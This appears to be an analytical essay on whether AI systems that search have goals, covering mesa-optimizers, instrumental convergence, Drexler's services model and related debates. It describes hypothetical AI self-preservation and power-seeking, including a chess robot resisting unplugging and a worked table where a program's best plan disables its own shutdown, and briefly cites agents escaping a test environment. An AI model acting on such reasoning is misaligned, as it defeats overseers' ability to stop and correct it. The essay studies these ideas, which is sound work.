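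However, predicting a text can take more work than writing it. Somebody who writes "8,051 = 83 × 97" can choose the two primes first and multiply them. A model that reads the line from left to right sees 8,051 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. If the author of a text used search, a good enough predictor might have to search too. The simulator view also best fits models trained only to predict text. Developers now commonly train language models further with rewards for good answers, which favors models that do more than continue a text plausibly.

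### What "no explicit search" leaves open

Ruoss and colleagues say that their system plays without explicit search. This claim describes the program around the network, and even there it is open to dispute, because the program scores every legal move and plays the best one, which is a search one move deep. Monroe and Chalmers write that this method emulates "a search of depth 1", and Miłosz and colleagues call it a one-ply value lookup, a ply being one player's turn. The objection does not apply to Leela's policy network, which reached almost the same tournament rating with a single pass per move.

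A more serious objection is that the network could be searching internally. Training rewards accurate outputs however the network calculates them, so gradient descent could have produced a network that uses its layers to follow a few lines of play, if doing so made its estimates more accurate. Ruoss and colleagues note that transformers (the type of network they used) may learn to carry out this kind of iterative computation across layers. They compared networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two. This is compatible with a short internal search, but extra layers also help networks with tasks that involve no search.

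Results on forced mates are similarly ambiguous. Miłosz and colleagues found that a Leela network, playing each move in a single pass, solved 99.9% of positions with a mate in one move, 92.6% with a mate in three and 58.0% with a mate in five. The extra moves in longer puzzles only partly explain this decline, since a player who was right 99.9% of the time on each move would still solve more than 99% of the five-move puzzles. Either an internal search that runs out of layers or heuristics that become less reliable as the winning idea gets further away would produce the same pattern. Only experiments on the activations can distinguish the two, and some have already found look-ahead inside Leela.

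Millidge recognised this possibility in a postscript. He thought powerful internal search would be difficult for current networks because a single pass has a fixed length and can't loop or branch as a tree search does. One commenter called this overconfident, arguing that nobody knows what kind of network a direct optimiser requires. The fixed number of layers limits how long an internal search could run, but a network could still compare a few options in parallel.

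The same uncertainty lies behind a dispute over whether the distinction adds anything to the older idea of a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary by the LessWrong user DragonGod, describes a direct optimiser as one that chooses actions to optimise an objective as it runs. A commenter replied that this sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer. The terms overlap, but a mesa-optimizer is specifically a direct optimiser that arose through training. Stockfish's tree search is direct optimisation but not a mesa-optimizer, because people programmed it. Millidge asks whether amortised training sometimes produces a direct optimiser inside the network.

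His distinction does add a name for the alternative and an account of its drawbacks and where it is likely to fail. But "amortised" can mean either that a model acquired its ability by fitting a function to many examples, or that it produces an answer without comparing options when it runs. Another commenter on DragonGod's summary pointed out that a program can learn a standard direct optimisation algorithm from data. Such a program would be amortised only in the first sense. Nearly all trained models are amortised in the first sense. Whether they are also amortised in the second depends on what happens in their activations, which we can't determine from the training method alone.

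## The view that a searching program has no goals of its own

Writers who think a program can search without having goals of its own rely on three arguments, often without separating them. The procedure argument is that a program only follows instructions, so any goal belongs to the people who wrote them. The bounded-space argument is that a program can't pursue its objective by means outside the space it searches. The selection argument is that training favours systems that perform well on tasks, not systems that try to keep themselves going.

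These arguments have different conclusions. The procedure argument, if it works, applies to every program anyone could write. Under the bounded-space argument, a program can have a goal but is limited in how it can pursue that goal. The selection argument is about what training usually produces, so it allows exceptions. Refuting one argument may therefore not refute the others.

### The procedure argument

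Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers program that learned from experience, made a version of this argument in *Science* in 1960. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*), and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. He was answering Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which warned that learning machines may develop strategies their programmers did not foresee. Samuel could have accepted that possibility, since an unforeseen way of winning at checkers still serves the aim a person chose.

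*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 post from the Utrecht University research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, applies the argument to more recent AI. It replies to Stephen Omohundro, who argued that goal-seeking systems would tend to develop drives such as acquiring resources. The post argues that people define both the search space of chess and the algorithm that searches it, so the program "has no goals: we have". It also argues that neural networks and evolutionary techniques do not change this, because they are only other ways of finding good strategies within the same space.

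In *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that reasons about advanced AI as though it had preferences. Fortnow thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, an idealised device that follows simple instructions to turn input into output. Such a device can still be very hard to understand, since Rice's theorem implies that no general method can work out from a program's code what its output will be like. But Fortnow warns against treating our failure to understand an algorithm as evidence that it has desires. If an AI system seems to pursue a goal, he considers that "a property of its training".

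With its hidden premise written out, the argument runs:

1. A program only carries out instructions.
2. People supply the instructions, the search space and the objective.
3. A system that only carries out other people's instructions, for an objective they chose, has no goal of its own.
4. Therefore a searching program has no goal of its own.

This view seems right for a satnav, but less clearly so for a trained network, since nobody wrote the steps it follows. If training produced a mesa-optimizer, its objective might differ from the one its developers intended, and it would then be odd to say the goal was theirs.

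Fortnow's remark about training also explains only where goal-like behaviour comes from. A goal can have an outside cause and still be independent, like the woman's wish to stay close to her sister. The Utrecht author makes a more cautious claim too, that no current technique produces AI with goals "in exactly the same way as we ourselves have goals". This claim is easier to accept, but it leaves open whether AI systems could have goals in some other way.

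### The objection from brains

The standard objection is that brains may follow rules too. Neurons fire according to physical and chemical laws, and no single neuron has goals. If a system that follows rules could not have goals, people would have none either. One of Fortnow's readers asked him whether he thought brains do something fundamentally different from computation and, if so, by what mechanism. Another suggested that what looks like instruction-following at a low level could be agency at a higher one.

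Versions of this objection were already circulating when Samuel wrote. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, recounts that Wiener saw no essential difference between a person's intentional movement and a torpedo following its target, because feedback explains both. John Kemeny, in a 1955 popular account of Turing machines, found no conclusive evidence of an essential gap between people and machines. Samuel wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. He left out the possibility that people's actions are mechanical and their wills are still real, which is roughly what many philosophers believe.

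A defender who denies that brains are mechanical would need to explain what they do instead. A better reply is to accept that mechanical systems can have goals and look for another difference between brains and programs. The philosopher Maarten Boudry finds one in natural selection. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that we use the word "goal" for two different things: the drives of evolved creatures, which persist across contexts and are tied to a sense of self and an impulse to preserve it, and the narrow, context-dependent targets of programs.

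Boudry argues that programs lack a stake in the outcome. A moth whose wing markings fool predators does not know it is deceiving them, but the genes for those markings spread if the deception works, and this feedback gives the genes an interest in its success. A deployed language model's future spread, he argues, does not depend on whether it deceives a user.

This reply answers the objection, but it no longer relies on the procedure argument. On Boudry's account, a program lacks goals because of its history, not because it follows instructions, so a program with a different history might have them. He accepts this, and thinks that millions of rounds of natural selection in the wild could produce AI systems with drives of their own. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

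It is also doubtful that a goal needs this kind of history. People take vows of celibacy or devote themselves to chess problems, and these goals are their own even though pursuing them does nothing to spread their genes. Natural selection may explain how people came to have goals, but it may not be the only way to get them. A machine could likewise have a goal of its own, whatever its history.

### The bounded-space argument

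The Utrecht author's main argument is a different one. It grants, for the sake of discussion, that a chess program has the goal of winning, and denies that this goal could ever lead the program beyond chess:

1. An objective has meaning only relative to the search space on which people defined it.
2. A chess program's search space contains only chess.
3. Therefore a chess program can't pursue winning by means outside chess.

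This view is plausible because the f in the formula x∗ = argmax f(x) scores only the candidates in X. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game, so X has 20 members. Taking over a second computer to think faster is not one of them, so f gives it no score. More computing power would let the program look further ahead and score the moves more accurately, but its answer would still be one of the 20. The author calls a chess program that steps outside chess to win "impossible by definition".

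The author concedes that a program searching a wider space would find a wider range of means. If people teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, they should not be surprised when it kills its opponent. The author does not consider this a counterexample, since people chose to put killing in the drone's space. But the concession is a large one, because it makes Omohundro's worry quite reasonable for the drone, though far-fetched for an ordinary chess program, even though both search for ways to win at chess. The argument is reassuring only to the extent that somebody has kept dangerous actions out of the space.

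The score matters as well as the search space. Killing the opponent helps the drone only if the result counts as a win under its objective, perhaps because a player who runs out of time loses. A programmer could give such a win a score of zero if she thought of it beforehand.

A chess program's search space is easy to check because the rules determine every legal move. An agent with tools is harder to check because its space includes whatever its commands can do on any computer it can reach. The Utrecht author doubts that it makes sense to ask what space human intelligence searches, since that space would have to be infinite in so many dimensions. If this doubt is justified, the argument is least reassuring about the most general systems, because nobody can say what lies outside their space.

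Even where the argument succeeds, it does not show that a program lacks goals. A prisoner alone with a chessboard may want very much to win, even though he can do little to win except play well.

### The selection argument

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, published the fullest version of the selection argument in November 2025 as "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything". He revised and renamed it in January 2026, and it now appears on his site AI Prospects as *The Resource Frame*. In outline:

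1. What a selection process favours determines what it produces.
2. Evolution favoured organisms that survived and reproduced, so animals' abilities developed in the service of survival and reproduction.
3. Training favours weights that do well on tasks, and a system's own persistence is not part of the score.
4. Therefore trained systems do not have basic survival drives by default.

An animal that dies before reproducing passes on nothing, so every living animal descends from ancestors that stayed alive long enough to breed. But when a network performs badly in training, gradient descent uses its errors to calculate the next version. Engineers also choose network designs and training methods by their results on tasks. They can copy a finished model, switch it off and start it again later. A single product may combine dozens of models that run briefly for one task, in which case there is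 no lasting individual to preserve.

Drexler calls the default result "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence to a task when someone prompts it or gives it a role. His standard example is translation. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described a translation system as a function that takes in one string of characters and returns another. The system would translate better if it knew more about history, chemistry and human motivation. But even with superhuman knowledge, it would only turn one text into another, and Drexler does not regard it as an agent.

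In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report that develops the talk's ideas, Drexler proposes that advanced AI could consist of many services, each performing a bounded task. Some services would develop new ones, so AI as a whole could keep improving without any single system trying to improve itself. Some would be agents, such as self-driving cars, but with limited goals.

Such systems can appear to want to survive. A self-driving car avoids crashes that would destroy it, and useful software tends not to be scrapped. These tendencies are behavioural goals, like the thermostat's. Drexler calls them tropisms, a word for movements such as a plant's growth towards light, and denies that they amount to a will.

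The report also discusses a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if it were maximising the average value of some score for outcomes, called utility. Drexler argues that this does not imply that every sufficiently rational AI system has some large goal to maximise, because the conditions are very easy to meet. A system that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once and has no chance to contradict itself, so calling such a system a utility maximiser tells us very little about it.

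Drexler's best-known opponents, Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, argue that almost any final goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, which are called convergent subgoals. Drexler accepts the reasoning but points out that it assumes a system that acts on a final goal, not one that can only reason about such goals. A translation system, for example, could explain convergent subgoals without having any. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) also describe the argument that advanced AI would seek power as depending on "certain assumptions".

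### How much the default covers

Drexler names several exceptions, which he calls "contingent agency". Language models learn from text about people who want to stay alive and gain power, and they can imitate those people when the context prompts it. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system based on rewards for its actions, can produce goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour. In his 2018 talk, Drexler warned of "nasty scenarios" if someone gave a reinforcement learner open access to the internet, told it to maximise money and put no checks in place. Developers can also deliberately build a system that maintains goals over time.

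He thinks these exceptions are easier to deal with than basic drives would be, because they come from particular choices that developers can change. He also denies that reinforcement learning makes a system want rewards, or that training a system to win a game makes it want to play.

The exceptions are broad, however. Developers train today's leading language models on human writing, commonly train them further with rewards, and increasingly build them into agents that work for long periods. Self-preserving behaviour may therefore not be rare, even if Drexler is right that these systems don't have survival drives built in as animals do.

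*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training could produce drives that nobody scored, if they helped with the task. Evolution similarly selected for reproductive success, but people want hot meals for their own sake, because wanting them happened to help their ancestors reproduce. Drexler, by contrast, writes that a continuous self with a drive to preserve itself "isn't even useful for performing tasks". This is plausible for translating a paragraph, but less so for running a business for a year, since a system that let someone shut it down in March would miss its December targets.

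Selection can also happen after training, when some models spread and others disappear. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that natural selection among AI systems will give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. Boudry and Friederich respond to him in *The Selfish Machine*. According to Boudry's (2026) summary in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, they argue that AI development is more like animal domestication, because people decide which systems "reproduce" and favour friendly, obedient ones. Drexler also compares AI development to domestication, but warns that systems selected to please people can harm them, as social media feeds do when companies optimise them for engagement.

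Domestication is an awkward analogy for the claim that AI has no goals. Thousands of years of breeding have made dogs friendly, but they still want food and will steal it from the table. Dogs inherited that drive from wild ancestors, and AI systems have no such ancestors. But language models have a partial substitute in their training text, because the people who wrote it were all products of evolution.

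Drexler's revised essay adds the argument that his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI system becomes a dangerous autonomous agent, whereas he need only show that some designs avoid this. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence always brings such drives, but a weaker one to someone who worries about the designs companies will actually choose.

Responsive agency also describes only when a system starts work. Boudry writes that today's systems will sit idle forever if nobody asks them anything. Once asked, though, a system can still do harm that nobody requested. Two of Boudry's readers made a similar point by citing a 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

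## The view that searching for outcomes amounts to having a goal

A satnav returns a list of turns, but somebody has to drive them. Suppose a program instead predicts what each of several plans would do in the world, ranks the plans by those results and carries out the best one. Its behaviour then depends on the ranking much as a person's behaviour depends on what she wants. If circumstances change, the program picks a different plan, but still the one with the highest-ranked result.

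Some AI researchers conclude that a program that searches for outcomes has a goal in the sense that matters for predicting what it will do. They add that very different rankings of outcomes favour many of the same steps, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, so a strong enough search over plans would tend to choose those steps whatever outcome it was looking for.

### The chess robot

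*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) set out this argument, and the Utrecht post on AI drives was a reply to it. Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. His standard example is a robot that values winning as many chess games as possible. An unplugged robot wins no more games, so a plan that prevents the unplugging scores higher than one that allows it.

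*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) extends the example. More computing power would improve the robot's play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot has reason to break into computers and rob banks. Its score gives no negative weight to murder, so killing a persistent roboticist would also be a good plan by that score. The robot would also resist an engineer who tried to make it value checkers as well as chess, because it would then play less chess.

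The argument starts from a system that already has a goal. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. The definition applies whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. An ordinary chess program arguably falls outside it because the program considers only chess moves.

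Omohundro gives a reason to expect clear goals in systems that can rewrite themselves. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, burning fuel and ending up no better off. A system that noticed such a loop in its own preferences would have reason to remove it. Omohundro expects this process to end in an explicit utility function, which assigns a score to each outcome.

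Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is more cautious about a related argument, that an agent should make its beliefs consistent because it could otherwise lose money to a clever bookmaker. He writes that this may not be worth the effort if the agent doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker.

Bostrom's paper separates two claims that Omohundro combines. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends, and a search for good plans can serve any end, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain steps, called convergent subgoals, serve almost any final goal. His examples include self-preservation, acquiring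 resources, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better and improving technology. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. His example is filing a tax return, which most people have good reason to do but nobody would call a drive.

### Three objectives and five plans

Unrelated objectives can favour the same steps. In a small example, a program runs on one computer, and its owner intends to switch off everything it runs on after five days. The program scores plans by their results over ten days. Its objective could be the number of digits of pi it calculates, old newspaper pages it transcribes, or galaxies it labels in telescope photographs. In a day, one computer can calculate 100 million digits, transcribe 2,000 pages or label 3,000 galaxies. Two days of studying old typefaces would let it transcribe 5,000 pages a day.

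| Plan | Digits of pi (millions) | Newspaper pages | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work until the shutdown | 500 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Study typefaces for two days, then work until the shutdown | 300 | 15,000 | 9,000 |
| Spend two days obtaining a second computer, then work on both until the shutdown | 600 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Spend one day disabling the shutdown, then work | 900 | 18,000 | 27,000 |
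| Spend three days obtaining a second computer and disabling the shutdown, then work on both | 1,400 | 28,000 | 42,000 |

All three objectives rank the last plan first and the fourth plan second. Studying typefaces helps only with newspapers. Nobody gave the program a preference for staying switched on, and it doesn't need one, because more time and more machines help with almost any kind of work.

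But the result depends on details such as how many days of work the objective counts. If it counts only the first five days, disabling the shutdown wastes a day. The best plan is then to obtain a second computer if the task involves pi or galaxies, and to study typefaces if it involves newspapers. If the objective counts only the first three days, the program should start work immediately. Bostrom accordingly limits his argument for self-preservation to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. He adds that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks advanced technology, or for one whose competitors have already taken them.

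A modest goal is less safe than it seems. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using more resources to check that there are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and no other action scores higher, it has no reason to stop.

An engineer could also give a score of zero to any plan that disables the shutdown. The program would then choose as it does with the five-day objective. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for this kind of counteraction, but he warns that a capable system will treat a barrier as a problem to solve, for instance by building another system to do what it can't do itself. The engineer's rule would need to cover plans that nobody had listed, such as persuading the owner's assistant to leave the computer on.

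### Optimized for, and optimizing for

The program in the example has a ranking because somebody wrote one, but it is unclear whether a trained network contains one. Hubinger and colleagues addressed this by distinguishing a system's purpose, which is what it is optimized for, from its goal, which is what it optimizes for. Every trained network has a purpose, because training selected it by some score, but it has a goal in their sense only if it is an optimizer.

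Their definition of an optimizer has two parts. The system must search internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies, and it must look for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Behaviour alone can't qualify a system, which is why a bottle cap fails. (Critics have since questioned whether internal search is the right test.)

Training can then involve two optimizers. The base optimizer is the learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, and the base objective is the score it uses to choose between networks. If the resulting network also searches, it is a mesa-optimizer, a term coined as the opposite of "meta-optimizer". The mesa-objective is the score this network uses to choose between its own outputs, and it is whatever score happened to produce good performance in training.

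Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that learns to navigate mazes. The base objective is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. A network that looks for doors would therefore get the same training score as one that looks for red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, only the first network will go to a door. The second will navigate to a red object just as skilfully, so it keeps its ability in the new maze but doesn't pursue the intended objective.

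A simple heuristic, "move towards red", could fail in the same way, so such a failure doesn't prove that a network searches. Search would matter more if the route to a red object were new and complicated. A mesa-optimizer works out its actions from its mesa-objective, so Hubinger and colleagues expect it to pursue that objective more robustly than the base objective when circumstances change.

### When training might produce search

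A network needs to search only if search helps it in training. Tic-tac-toe has simple rules for perfect play, so there a network gains nothing from searching. Hubinger and colleagues think search becomes more useful as situations become more varied, and they give a small model to show why. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of options that remain. Suppose that training can supply P bits, and that the network will meet N different situations, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training spends f(x) bits on giving the network the ability to do x bits of search for itself, and divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets a total of

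(P − f(x)) / N + x

In the model, training favours the x that makes this total largest. Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, so the network's own search supplies only 5 of about 1,000 bits. With 100 situations, it supplies 50 of 125. With 200, the best x puts everything into search, which supplies all 100 bits. Search's share grows with the number of situations because preparation has to be divided among them, while the network can use its whole search ability on each one.

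Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important is probably that each situation requires a completely different policy. But a new chess position may contain a familiar fork, and the language models that did arithmetic reused the same heuristics across many sums. When preparation for one situation also helps in others, training is less likely to produce search.

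The second main argument is about compression. A network could solve one long maze by storing every turn, but a general procedure for solving mazes might take less space to store. If training favours simple solutions, it could produce the general procedure even when the network sees only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that memory would make search easier to learn, and that predicting people might require search, since people plan.

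Other conditions make a network less likely to learn search. If training penalises slow calculation, it favours ready-made heuristics. If an outer program already searches, the network may gain less from searching itself. Developers could also keep each system's tasks narrow, as in Drexler's proposal for many separate services. And gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure if a partial one is useless. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, although other researchers have since offered a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban as an example.

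### Search that accepts any objective

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, develops the compression argument in *What's General-Purpose Search*. Many people doubt that training would produce search, he thinks, because they imagine a crude version in which a system comes up with whole plans and throws out the bad ones. People planning a trip to the grocery store start with the tightest constraint instead. Someone with a full calendar first finds a free hour, then picks a shop near wherever she will be, and then remembers that the frozen food has to go straight home. Starting with the free hour rules out most possible trips without her having to consider each one.

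Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that works well for that goal. He calls such a process retargetable because the same machinery can work on different goals. He expects training to favour it for three reasons. First, a compact solution fixes fewer of the network's weights, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to find one. Second, training on varied tasks favours general procedures, and one general procedure takes less room than many specialised ones. Third, a search can often break a problem into smaller searches. For example, a procedure that finds routes between any two cities can plan a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle by finding one route to Sacramento and another from there to Seattle.

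Efficient search needs heuristics, which tend to be specialised, and this might seem to be a problem for the view. Wentworth replies that a system can generate heuristics by ignoring some of the constraints. Ignoring a maze's walls, for instance, gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is still a useful guide to getting through the maze. He also argues that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, it helps a busy person to check her calendar first whether she is planning a workout or a holiday.

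This makes general-purpose search a plausible product of training if, as Wentworth specifies, the network is flexible enough to implement it and the environment is varied enough to reward it. But he defines such search by its inputs and outputs. The network that learned to give driving directions also accepts any destination in the city, yet it doesn't compare routes. So a system could be retargetable over a fairly broad range without searching in the sense of considering candidates and choosing among them.

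A retargetable search procedure also isn't tied to any particular goal, since it can look for a way to Sacramento and then for a way to Seattle. If researchers found one inside a network, they would know that the network could pursue many objectives, but not which of them it would pursue. That would depend on what supplied the objective. A user's prompt might assign it, or another part of the network might supply the same one every time, which would be much closer to a goal of the system's own. Wentworth sees this as an opportunity, because researchers who found the search process might be able to point it at an objective they chose.

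### Long tasks and wanting

In 2023, Nate Soares argued that ability and goals are linked, without assuming any particular mechanism inside the system. AI was then poor at long projects, such as large feats of engineering, and didn't seem to want much. Soares claimed these were more or less the same fact. He counts a system as wanting an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever it feels, if anything. This is close to what we called a behavioural goal.

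He reasons that a plan made in advance can't cover every surprise in a long project. A research project with 30 experiments, each with two possible results, has 2³⁰ possible sequences of results, or more than a billion. A system that completes such a project has to revise its plan as results come in. If each revision took it towards a different target, it would rarely finish anything, so it has to keep aiming at the same outcome.

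Soares also claimed, with even less argument by his own account, that the outcome a system steers towards needn't be the one its developers trained it on or asked for. If it isn't, he said, people who try to shut the system down are one more obstacle for it to get around.

Several commenters accepted some version of the first claim but denied that it supports the second. One replied that if a system finds good ways round obstacles whenever a user asks it to achieve X, the user can change what it "wants" by asking for something else. Arguments about dangerous AI depend on people being unable to do this. The same commenter didn't see why a long project needs more than a system that can identify, at each stage, which action would do most to achieve X. Another suggested that it matters where one draws the boundary of the system, because a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the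 next step may steer persistently towards an outcome even if the model inside it would help with any outcome.

A third commenter pointed out that a chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing when someone tips over the board. If that counts as wanting to win, then knowing what a system wants doesn't help us much in predicting what it will do away from the board. If it doesn't count, a system can make long plans without wanting anything. Soares's defenders could reply that chess is unusually orderly, and that his argument is about projects where someone may well disrupt the plan. One defender argued that a system able to answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have goals, and that its main goal was unlikely to be answering questions.

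One sceptic gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 an AI system could write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. If so, he was 85% confident that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it, without general goals that carry over from one situation to another. That implies roughly a 60% chance of both. The date has passed, but a contest between novels could settle only the first prediction. The sceptic said he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept, and another commenter thought this problem of definition was almost the whole disagreement.

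Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the claim in the third chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*, they write that building AI that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make it want things. They again mean that it will behave as though it wants things, by anticipating obstacles and staying on target. Another supplement, *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, gives an example of the drives they think training could produce. In it, training on many problems leaves Sable, a fictional AI, with tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill and never to waste a scarce resource.

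These tendencies matter because they would be present whatever the user asked for. Wentworth's essay suggests a way they could arise. A search process can save work by storing solutions to problems that keep coming up, and the shared subgoals come up under a wide range of objectives. A network might therefore learn "get more resources" as a habit instead of working it out each time. But a habit of saving resources for whatever task is at hand is different from wanting resources when there is no task. Sable is fictional, so it isn't evidence about which of the two training would produce.

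### From one search to the next

The argument is weakest where it moves from the objective of one search to an objective that governs a system across all its searches. For ten days, the program that transcribes newspapers has reason to obtain a second computer and, by Omohundro's logic, to resist an engineer who wants to switch it to galaxies. But its score doesn't cover the eleventh day, so if the engineer gives it a new objective then, the old one gives it no reason to object.

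Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge a gap of this kind in a footnote. They worry about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They consider this assumption reasonable, but say that it needs further work and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

Searching for outcomes would amount to having a goal if training built a single objective into the network and every search used it, as in the maze network that always looks for red things. It would also do so if one lasting objective determined the objectives of all the smaller searches, as when someone studies French because she wants a job in Paris. The ability to search doesn't imply either condition. One of Soares's critics said that he could pursue arbitrary goals for as long as he liked without his whole life serving any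 one of them. On this view, a system can use optimization when it needs to without optimization governing everything it does.

People are an awkward case for the argument, although its supporters often cite them as an example. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) includes "the messy case of human motivations" among four possible weaknesses of the theory. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift. Someone may decide to have a child even though she expects it to give her new values. Another of Soares's readers noted that many of his own wants, such as getting outdoors every day, come and go without resistance. The usual answer is that these are means to deeper goals, such as health or status, which do last. That may be right, but it implies that a capable planner can pursue many objectives without protecting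 them.

Developers may also have no need to close the gap. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, and that such systems mostly shouldn't have long-term goals about how the world turns out. Drexler makes the similar point that a system can reason about final goals without acting on any. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers will settle for this. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, also from their book's website, argues that passivity conflicts with usefulness. It adds that many people who seem lazy will grab all the resources they can in a board game, so a system that looks undemanding may only lack easy opportunities.

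Even if the gap remains, a single long task can be enough to cause trouble. The newspaper program can rank disabling the shutdown first because of an objective somebody typed in that morning, without having a goal that lasts beyond its ten days.

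## The view that search and goals are separate properties

Finding out that a program searches would settle whether it has goals only if the two always went together, and some researchers argue that they don't. Search is a way of producing an output, while a behavioural goal depends only on what a system reliably brings about. A system could therefore have both, one or neither:

| | Behavioural goal | No behavioural goal |
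|---|---|---|
| **Search** | A chess engine during a game | A route planner that answers a query and stops |
| **No search** | A thermostat, or a trained policy that steers a car | A bottle cap |

Whether a system that searches also has a behavioural goal depends partly on what the search is connected to. The chess engine works towards checkmate against any opponent, and if the opponent makes an unexpected move, it searches again from the new position. The route planner also searches, but it prints a list of turns and stops, and it does nothing if the driver misses one. If someone connected the same code to a car's steering and ran it again at every crossing, the car would have a behavioural goal.

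Reliably producing an output is a weak test of whether a system has a goal. The planner passes by putting a short route on the screen, but every working calculator would pass too. A stricter test is to disturb the outcome and see whether the system corrects for it. *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019) draws a similar line between systems that solve an optimization problem and systems that optimize their environment. A SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, is in the first group, and a person is in the second.

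A thermostat corrects for an open window without considering any alternatives. The network that learned to give driving directions does something harder. Suppose it learned a simple rule: drive east or west until the destination is due north or south, then drive towards it. If the destination is three blocks east and two north, and a police officer diverts the car one block north after its second block, a memorised list of five moves would take the car one block too far north. The network runs again at the new crossing and still arrives, and the rule works from all 120 other crossings in the city. The rule would fail if a street were closed, so the network has the goal only across a certain range of circumstances.

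The bottle cap keeps water in whether the bottle is upright or upside down, but it doesn't tighten itself if someone loosens it by half a turn.

### Natural selection and novelty search

Natural selection fits the description of a search, but it is less clear whether it has a goal. When soot darkened the trees of industrial England, dark peppered moths became common because birds found them harder to see. When the air became cleaner, pale moths returned. Selection produced camouflage both times, though in different colours, and a generous observer might count camouflage as a behavioural goal. However, selection only acts on variants that already exist, according to how well they reproduce at the time, and it has not kept most species from going extinct.

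In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) describe natural evolution as a search with no final objective, and they built a program that extends this idea. It evolves small neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot senses the distance to the nearest wall in six directions and roughly where the exit lies. The program tests each network in the maze, and the highest-scoring networks reproduce with mutations.

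The usual score would be how close the robot ends up to the exit. Novelty search instead scores how far it ends up from where other robots have ended:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k

Here x is the robot's final position, μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions of other robots, and dist is the squared distance. The exit's position does not appear in the formula. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, and one that stops 10, 10 and 20 units away scores 200.

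The harder of two mazes had dead ends that led towards the exit, so a robot had to move away from the exit before it could reach it. Lehman and Stanley ran each version of the program 40 times. The program solved the maze in 3 runs when it scored robots by closeness to the exit, in 4 when it scored them at random, and in 39 when it scored them by novelty, after testing an average of about 35,000 robots. A robot stuck in a dead end near the exit gets a good closeness score, and a mutant that leaves the dead end scores worse and dies out. Under novelty search, robots in the dead end stop scoring well once a few have been there.

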